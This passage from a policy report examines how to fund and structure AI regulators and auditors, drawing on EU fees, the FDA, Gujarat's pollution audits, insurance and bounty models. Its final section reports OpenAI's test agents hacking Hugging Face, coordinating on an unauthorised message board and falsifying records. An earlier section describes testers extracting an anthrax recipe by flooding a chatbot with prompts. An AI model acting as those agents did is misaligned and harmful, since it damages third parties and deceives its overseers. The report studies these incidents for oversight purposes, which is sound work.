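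The court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) quotes the judges as finding no error in the obligation to pay. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026.

By then there were eleven cases about the fee. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat were challenging the use of group-wide profits as well as the user numbers. These companies sued even though the formula specifies users, profits and a cap, so the undefined shares in Illinois and New York seem likely to draw lawsuits too. The states could reduce that risk by deciding how to measure each company's share, which data to use and how to treat affiliates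 before they send the first bills.

### Dependence on a few payers

An agency that gets most of its money from four companies may hesitate to upset them. In the invented example, Developer 1 provides 60% of the budget if the agency divides the cost in proportion to revenue. If that company left, the other three would have to cover the whole $4.8 million, and Developer 2's bill would rise from $1.44 million to $3.6 million. Equal shares would reduce Developer 1's part of the budget to 25%, but Developer 4 would have to pay more.

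The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US regulator of savings banks, illustrates a risk of funding regulators through fees. It was funded by the banks it supervised, and the largest, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. Its examiners found hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual over several years, but the agency did little to force changes before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the agency two years later. A single case cannot prove that the fees caused the leniency, since regulators with other sources of money also failed before the financial crisis. But banks could switch to another regulator and take their fees with them, which gave the agency a reason to be lenient.

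A developer in Illinois stops owing the levy only if it stops developing, deploying and operating frontier models in the state. Giving up its customers there to save a few million dollars would make little sense for a company with revenue in the billions. It can still sue or lobby, but the European experience is fairly encouraging, since every platform paid its 2025 fee by the deadline, including those that were challenging it in court.

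Legislators can make the agency less vulnerable by writing the formula into the statute. Officials then cannot offer a friendly company a discount, and a company pays the same after a critical report as after a favourable one. A multi-year budget would also help, because developers would have fewer chances to lobby for cuts after an unwelcome investigation. But a new AI agency's costs are hard to predict that far ahead, as the Commission's 27% error after only one year suggests, so the budget would need a rule for deficits and surpluses.

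Governments can use tax money as a backstop for fees. Congress lets the FDA collect user fees only if the agency's tax funding stays above a minimum, so legislators can't simply replace tax money with fees. Under a similar rule, an AI agency would keep the tax-funded part of its budget if its largest fee payer went bankrupt.

### Whether fees buy speed or leniency

Critics of the FDA's user fees argue that an agency paid by drug companies will start to treat them as customers. The fees did make reviews much faster, as intended, and patients benefit when a good drug arrives a year earlier. It is harder to tell whether the agency now approves drugs that it would once have rejected or studied for longer.

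Some of the best evidence concerns the deadlines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than drugs it approved at other times to have safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a new warning on the label. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that hurried reviewers make more mistakes, not that companies paid for leniency. An agency funded by taxes could make the same mistakes if legislators gave it the same deadlines.

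This problem hardly arises under the Illinois levy, because the agency does not approve models and so cannot offer faster approval. It would matter a great deal if Congress set up a federal office that had to clear each model before release. A lead of a few weeks matters to developers, so they would probably pay generously for a quick answer. Congress could charge them an annual levy instead of a fee for each model, keep the industry out of negotiations over deadlines, and let the office extend a review whenever a test produced a worrying result.

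There is no direct evidence of how fees affect decisions about AI, because the state levies have not yet begun and neither the FDA nor the Office of Thrift Supervision closely resembles an AI agency. The state agencies could start gathering evidence by publishing their investigations alongside each developer's share of the budget. With only a few payers, a pattern would take years to emerge, but researchers could at least check whether the largest contributors were treated more leniently.

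### Fixed fees and small companies

A flat fee takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. The $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois and New York mostly solves this problem. Even if developers split the cost equally, one just above the threshold would pay 0.24% of its revenue in the example. The threshold also creates a jump in the fee, since a developer with $499 million in revenue would pay nothing and one with $501 million would owe $1.2 million. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue would shrink the jump to about $24,000.

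The law gives California's auditors no such protection. Some of the groups that test frontier models are small non-profits, and a flat fee of $200,000 could keep them off the register while hardly affecting a large accountancy firm. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug, and the accounting board does not charge the smallest listed companies. California's agency could charge auditors in proportion to their income from covered audits. If auditors earned a total of $100 million from these audits and the agency needed $5 million, each auditor would pay 5% of its own income from them, and an auditor without clients yet would pay nothing.

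## What public money can pay for

Governments can spend public money on their own testers or on helping others become good auditors. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended both. Respondents to its consultation had complained of too few qualified evaluators, too little funding, and poor access to data and computing power. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) therefore favoured more federal support for independent auditing and for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), including education, research, prizes, datasets, computing power and hiring experts into government. It also wanted the government to be able to do its own AI evaluations, as a backstop to private auditors. NTIA called the order of these steps an urgent question but left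 it to policymakers.

More than two years later, Congress has taken up parts of the list but has paid for little of it. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee approved bills on shared computing for researchers, training people to build trustworthy AI, and a permanent legal basis for the US testing centre, then called CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None had reached the floor by mid-September. NTIA is unlikely to fund the work itself. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, proposes $51 million for the agency and mentions only its broadband work.

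### Staff and computing for public testers

Britain spends far more than the United States on testing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, this would raise the institute's budget to about £106 million a year. The money was part of a package of more than £700 million, most of which will go to other things, such as cyber defence and British AI companies. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the package also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will be closer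 to an emergency service than to an auditor, detecting AI systems that operate outside their intended controls and responding to them.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, shows why testers need experts and computers. Four of the institute's staff tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused until they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and then it produced a list of materials and a recipe. Judging whether such a recipe would work also requires someone who knows enough biology.

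Computing costs add up even when each attempt at a task is cheap. Suppose a public tester gives a model 1,000 tasks, repeats each one ten times because the model's answers vary, and pays $5 per attempt. One round would cost $50,000. Testing five versions each of 12 models in a year would cost $3 million.

That would be 30% of CAISI's budget, since Congress gave the centre no more than $10 million for fiscal 2026. The House committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call reports that he withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

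The British institute's budget is roughly nine times the US centre's. The institute receives £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate in the Star's article, and the US centre has $10 million. The Star compares that $10 million with £360 million of government money for the institute, which makes the difference nearly fiftyfold, but the £360 million must cover several years.

Even well-funded institutes struggle to recruit. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. If a tester stays for two years and needs six months to learn the work, the government spends a quarter of that person's salary on training.

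A larger budget would let the institute run more tests on the models that companies agree to share, but it would not oblige any company to give it more access. The institute says its work with AI companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the top models.

A government can also buy expertise by contract. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help for its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The contracts covered risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A contract lets an office use a specialist team for a few months without creating permanent posts, but the office still needs staff who can judge the team's work.

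### Test methods and young assurance firms

If one firm spends £1 million on a better way to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, its competitors can copy the method once it is published. Because the firm pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, private companies will probably invest too little in such research. The UK government found weak market incentives to invest in new assurance methods.

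Its answer was the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The OECD's policy catalogue entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed the fund as active in July and says it will pay for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI. The fund is small for its purpose. Britain has 524 companies in the assurance market, so an equal split would give each about £21,000. A grant of £500,000 would pay a small team for a year or two, but the fund could afford only 22 grants of that size.

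An earlier programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, split just over £500,000 among four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and anyone can now use the results.

The AI Security Institute's own grant programmes are larger, but they mostly support research into AI's dangers and how to prevent them. In one, the institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the programme's planned total as £8.5 million. A second programme offers £5 million for research on misuse and other security threats, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

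The biggest of the three programmes supports research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that some of this money comes from AI companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Auditors may be able to use some of the findings, but of the roughly £40 million the three programmes offer together, less than £12 million comes from the two that focus on assurance.

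### Standards, training and secure facilities

Public money can help charities and other groups with small budgets take part in standards committees. The EU already subsidises organisations, including ANEC, that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standard-setting.

Governments could also pay to try out a test before a committee writes it into a standard. Ten auditors could run the same test on the same model and compare their results. If each trial cost $30,000, the total would be $300,000, about as much as the cheapest frontier audit. If the auditors' conclusions differed widely, the committee would know the test was not ready. Singapore started a related pilot in February 2025, pairing assurance providers with organisations that use generative AI, to help establish common ways of testing it.

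**Training.** British assurance firms told the government that they train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use. This is risky for a small firm, because an AI company may hire away the auditors it trains. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that audits require, and that AI companies often lure them with lucrative offers.

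A government could make its training grants conditional on service. The US CyberCorps programme pays for students' degrees in cybersecurity, and in return they work in government for about as long as the scholarship lasted. A similar programme for AI auditors could also count work at an independent audit firm towards the service requirement. Subsidising exams and certificates would be premature in Britain, where the government first has to establish which skills an auditor needs.

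**Computing and facilities.** Since 2024 a US pilot called the National AI Research Resource has given researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. The House committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent. Obernolte argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Free computing lets a university team study models whose weights are public, but it does not help the team examine a model that the developer keeps secret.

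The government could pay for a shared, sealed facility where outsiders test secret models. Small auditors would not each have to build their own, and developers would have only one site to inspect. The facility would be a target for thieves, so part of its budget would have to go to guards and cybersecurity every year. The government should preferably buy the computing power itself, because a facility that relied on free credits from developers would depend on the companies it tests.

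### Government purchasing

A government can also create work for auditors through ordinary purchasing. In August 2026 Britain launched the first competitions under a £100 million scheme to buy technology from young AI companies. One of the four is for tools that test the security of AI agents, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Winners may receive some of the money in advance, and they keep the rights to what they develop, so they can sell it to others. An assurance firm that won a contract would gain a customer, and a customer is more useful evidence of demand than a grant.

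The scheme does not require suppliers that sell AI to the government to have an audit. The United States has used such a requirement for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011. An accredited outside assessor usually has to examine a cloud service's security before federal agencies use it. The supplier normally pays the assessor and can recover the cost through its prices.

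This approach can be hard on small suppliers. A £50,000 audit adds 2.5% to the cost of a £2 million contract and 50% to the cost of a £100,000 one. Departments can reduce the burden by accepting one another's audits, or by requiring audits only for systems that make important decisions about people. They also have to specify the audit's criteria and depth, because a supplier told only to get "an audit" will tend to choose the cheapest.

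Private buyers might do some of this without public money. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Kahn that large companies may demand audits of the models they buy, and that insurers and investors may demand audits too. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to Brundage's non-profit because it sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes. But private buyers mainly want to avoid their own losses, so a bank that buys a chatbot has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model helps strangers make weapons.

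### How much is needed

Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a US public auditor of advanced AI would need. They counted the public employees who work on auditing in other industries, then scaled the counts to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they took to be $25 billion.

| What the public body oversees | Actual staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
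| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, telecoms devices, accounting | About 30 or fewer each | Fewer than 30 each |

Stein and colleagues concluded that AI would need hundreds of auditing staff if its risks stayed high and a few companies continued to dominate the industry. They acknowledge that these comparisons are rough. The nuclear figure is so high because 40 people oversee a very small market, and the calculation multiplies that number by more than thirty. The method also assumes that auditing work grows with revenue. If the same developers doubled their sales without releasing more models, the estimate would double, although the auditors would have little more to do.

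Estimating staff from the tasks involved gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence about one threat could take up to 12 auditors. An office that examined five threats at each of four developers at the same time would need up to 240 people.

The budget of Brundage's non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), gives a rough idea of what they would cost. Kahn reports that in January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. This comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including everything else the organisation spends. At that rate, 240 people would cost about $111 million a year, and existing and proposed budgets would support the following numbers:

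| | Annual budget | Staff at AVERI's cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | 22 |
| House committee's bill | $20 million | 43 |
| UK institute, before the October increase | £66 million (about $88 million) | 190 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 215 |

The comparison is crude because AVERI promotes and studies audits but does not carry them out. A public tester would need much more computing power but would probably pay lower salaries. Even if the US centre's cost per person were half of AVERI's, it could afford fewer than 50 people, far short of "hundreds".

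Audits of ordinary high-risk systems should be much cheaper than frontier audits. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that outside verification of one such system would cost €3,000 to €7,500, while Brundage and colleagues put the lowest grade of frontier audit at $300,000 to $600,000. The Commission made its estimate before the standards existed, so the real price may be higher. A government could buy between 24 and 49 frontier audits at the lowest grade for £11 million, the size of the British innovation fund. It would own the reports, but the spending would do little to improve the next year's audits.

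### Whether subsidies would work

One objection to grants is that they fund auditors without creating demand for audits. The UK government expects the UK's AI assurance market to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year, and the government making the forecast is also promoting the industry. Independent auditors are still a relatively small part of the market. If companies have no reason to hire them, many will close when their grants end.

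A second objection is that public money may replace private money. The British institute's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and told the company what they had found. OpenAI would otherwise have had to find the flaw itself or pay someone else to. The public benefits from the repair, but a developer that expects free help from the government may spend less on its own testers. Governments could recover the cost through a fee or levy.

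Research on other industries suggests that public funding does not always displace private investment. A 2017 study by the economist Sabrina Howell compared small energy companies that narrowly won grants from the US Department of Energy with others that narrowly missed them. Early grants of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, while follow-on grants of up to $1 million had no such effect. This supports giving many small grants to young assurance firms. However, the energy companies were selling into a large existing market, which AI auditors may not have.

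Supporters of subsidies reply that creating demand by law is no use if nobody can do the work. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a version of this argument in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in British factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, but it began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills.

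Europe's medical device rules are a more recent example. The EU tightened them in 2021 and required many more devices to go through a notified body. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU then postponed its deadlines, in some cases to 2028, partly because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed. Some manufacturers contributed to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files, so more assessors alone would not have prevented it.

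But some mandates work without a subsidy. New York's bias audits require a fixed calculation that a competent statistician can do, and private firms offered the service without public grants. Auditors still lack reliable methods, however, for much of the work in the Illinois audits of frontier developers. Those audits begin in January 2028, so a grant awarded in early 2027 would leave less than a year to develop a method and train people to use it.

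Governments could guard against waste by paying only half the cost of a project and asking the firm to raise the rest from customers or investors. This would suit a tool that checks hiring software for bias, which employers might buy. But few customers would pay for research on whether a model can hide its abilities from a tester, so the government would have to cover the full cost.

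## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Public grants can help firms learn to audit AI, but most of those firms will then earn their income under the *client-pays model*, in which the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. Even a well-trained auditor with excellent tests therefore has reasons to be lenient.

Suppose a developer will pay $500,000 a year for an audit. It has little reason to pick an auditor known for delaying releases if a more accommodating one is available. The auditor it picks spends $400,000 a year on the work and keeps $100,000 as profit, for as long as the developer stays satisfied. A harsh first report could cost the auditor $400,000 in profit over the next four years. Someone may discover that a report was too lenient, but if the chance of a scandal is 1 in 50 and the scandal would cost the auditor $5 million, the expected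 loss is only $100,000.

An auditor that goes easy on a company is unlikely to be caught because few outsiders see the evidence, and a lenient audit of a dangerous model may go unnoticed for years. The auditor can also do this without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the company's explanation for a worrying result, or calling a serious problem minor.

Enron, a US energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. Enron had been hiding debts for years and went bankrupt in December 2001. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen's business collapsed within a year of the bankruptcy, so the risk of ruin had evidently not been enough to keep it strict.

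Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because companies pay some rating agencies and investors pay others. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

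### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

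The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Fixed at about $900 |
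| Rechecks | Very little oversight | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from $700 for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also rechecked some factories that were still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

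Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who makes up a reading there saves the cost of taking a sample and attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

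The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year) and reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned to, so better auditors cannot fully explain the drop.

The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of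 the effect depends on a few factories with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An assigned auditor whose work was never rechecked could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and if factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. Two years may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who rechecked them. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

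Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, and neither they nor officials can influence the choice. Factories again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. This suggests that a company can fund its own audit as long as it does not choose the auditor or negotiate the fee, which is encouraging for governments with little money. However, the experiment paid auditors from a central pool, so it did not test having factories pay a fixed price.

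### With only a handful of clients

Hiring tools resemble Gujarat's factories in some ways that matter for auditing. Many employers use them, many firms could audit them, and a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same records. A city could adopt the Gujarat design with few changes, assigning auditors at random, fixing their fee and rechecking a fifth of the reports.

Random rechecks work less well for frontier developers because there are so few of them. If a regulator rechecks a random 20% of audits, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of at least one recheck, but an auditor with two clients has only a 36% chance. The regulator could instead recheck every audit, but it would probably rerun only a sample of the tests in each, because repeating even the cheapest grade of frontier audit for six developers would cost at least $1.8 million a year.

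Misreporting is also harder to detect when there are few audits. In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just below the limit revealed that auditors were misreporting. With only six reports a year, a government could not tell whether AI auditors tend to place models just below a danger threshold.

Rechecking an AI audit is also harder. A rechecker in Gujarat could take another sample from the same pipe, but two competent AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing with the rechecker, auditors might learn to guess the rechecker's opinion. A bonus makes more sense for results that a second team can reproduce, such as how often one version of a model answers a fixed set of dangerous requests.

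Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Connecticut has set up a pilot that will approve at most five independent verification organisations (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). If one specialises in hacking and another in biological weapons, random assignment could send the wrong experts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, although this would increase the risk that they befriend the client's staff.

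A small market could help because a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this but doubt it is enough without public oversight. Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of only five firms that dominated the auditing of large companies.

### What each remedy leaves unsolved

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests and result-based fees | Direct profit from a favourable report | The hope of being hired again |
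| Rotation | Very long relationships | The value of a lenient reputation to the next client |
| Limits on consulting | Larger contracts that the auditor could lose | The audit fee itself |
| Assignment by a public body | The company's choice of auditor | Dependence on the body's competence and independence |
| Pooled fund | Direct payment by the company | The industry's shared interest in mild audits |
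| Insurers as assessors | Indifference to harm after the audit | Disasters too large for the insurer to pay for |

Illinois and California already ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor there can still expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie also point to auditors' personal interests. Many qualified people come from AI companies and may hold shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work for a developer later. The White House accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules.

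Rotation did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where an auditor who had to leave one factory could take a reputation for leniency to another. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. For frontier AI, rotation would waste scarce knowledge. If only three firms were qualified and each served for three years, a developer's first auditor would return six years after it left.

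Limits on consulting for audit clients keep auditors from judging their own advice and reduce the income a client can threaten to withdraw. Such limits would have removed more than half of Andersen's income from Enron, but left about $25 million a year in audit fees. They can also create a shortage of auditors in a small field. If a developer has taken advice from three of the four qualified firms, only one can audit it.

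If a public body assigns the auditors, a reputation for leniency no longer wins clients. The body must also fix the fee, because an assigned auditor that set its own price could charge whatever the developer would pay to avoid a bad report. Auditors would then want to please the public body, so that body's independence matters. A government that wants to avoid embarrassing a national champion could assign it a weak auditor year after year. Choosing auditors by random draw and publishing the results of each draw would make this harder.

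Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the assessors. Leading companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would owe about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them, and give them a protected way to report interference.

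If developers paid into a shared fund, a developer could no longer punish an assessor by withholding the fee, but the contributors might still jointly press for cheap, quick assessments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should provide the initial money. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and giving people outside the industry seats on the fund's board would weaken the contributors' collective pressure.

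### Insurers as assessors

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the risk assessment to the insurer. The insurer would examine a developer before setting the premium, or hire specialists to do it. It would have a financial reason to be accurate, because it would pay more in claims if it underestimated the risk and could lose the developer to another insurer if it overestimated it. The insurer would keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran, and could require it to fix problems as a condition of cover.

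Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a US product-testing organisation that fire insurers backed in 1894 because electrical fires were destroying buildings they had insured. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want a strict test. Buyers have less reason to want one when an AI model harms people who never used it, for example by attacking another company's computers.

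Insurers have little data on AI accidents, but they covered satellite launches before there was a record of losses, and charged more where they were unsure. Policies would normally last a year and cover the developer's whole business. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would prompt a new assessment.

The incentive weakens for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $50 million a year. An insurer with only $1 billion to lose would expect to lose $100,000 a year, so it would have little reason to investigate that risk. Weil acknowledges this limit and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. Developers could also share liability for one another's disasters, as US nuclear operators do. Weil adds that many precautions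 against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely.

Insurers also care only about harm they can be made to pay for. If courts hold that a developer is not liable when criminals misuse its model, the insurer can ignore that misuse. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on clear liability law as well as capital.

### Paying auditors to find violations

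A government could also pay auditors a bounty directly for each violation they catch. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that such bounties can prevent a market for good audits from forming, even though they seem efficient because only good auditors would earn them.

In the model, AI companies are racing to release a product, and those that skip safety work move faster. Every company must have an auditor, which can be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs an auditor one unit more than it earns from clients. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. A company sees which kind of auditor it has before it decides how to behave, but the government cannot tell thorough auditors from lax ones.

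The important case is a company that behaves safely only when its auditor is thorough. With a reward of 1.2 units, the auditor's profit is:

| Auditor | What the company does | Bounty for each violation caught | Payment that the auditor loses if it misses a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Behaves safely | −1 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Lax | Cuts corners | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a thorough auditor deters violations, so it has none to catch and loses one unit. Because a lax auditor breaks even, auditors gradually become lax, and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty does not solve this, because it pays nothing once companies have stopped committing violations.

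Bova recommends paying every auditor and taking the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. A thorough auditor then profits from deterring violations, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough.

The result depends on several assumptions. The simulations have 50 auditors and 50 companies, which copy whatever has worked for others. The benefit weakened when the number of AI companies was reduced to about 10, and there are fewer frontier developers than that. Having only about 10 auditors made no difference. Even in the favourable case, some auditors stay lax. If all companies become reliably safe, a lax auditor keeps the full 1.2 units without doing any work, so auditors can become complacent until companies start taking risks again. If a technology is not very dangerous, thorough auditors slow companies down for little benefit.

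The most demanding assumption is that the government learns of every miss. If it discovered only half of them, a lax auditor would keep the 1.2 units half the time and earn 0.6 on average, more than the thorough auditor's 0.2. For the thorough auditor to earn more at this payment, the government would have to discover more than five-sixths of the misses. Paying more would lower that share, to just over a fifth with a payment of 5 units.

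Rechecking audits, as Gujarat did, is one way to find what auditors missed without waiting for an accident. The state also paid bonuses for accuracy rather than for finding violations, so an auditor who truthfully reported a clean factory could earn as much as one who reported a dirty one. An AI regulator could likewise rerun auditors' tests and pay for accurate results whether or not they revealed a danger.

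### METR and OpenAI's computing credits

Auditors can depend on a company even if they refuse its money. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

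OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three worked at OpenAI for six days without payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. Some frontier audits at the lowest grade would cost that much in total.

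The credits paid for AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it planned to fix them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the basic terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions,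 but they stand by their conclusions.

METR has tried to limit such pressure. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as one example.

OpenAI's cooperation was the only practical way for METR to get access. No public body had a legal right to the transcripts that it could have passed on to METR. The investigators also considered it infeasible to study so much material in the time available without AI, and sending it to another company's model would have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they found gaps in the data, and increased the amount of text they could process per minute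 tenfold. Their unflattering report describes how about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, about 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the assessment informed the company's own analysis.

The credits are probably the easier problem to fix. METR could not use them to pay salaries, and a pooled fund or a government could buy the computing power next time. With an open-weight model running on a sealed computer at OpenAI, METR might also have avoided relying on a model that took part in the attack, although a weaker model could have made more mistakes.

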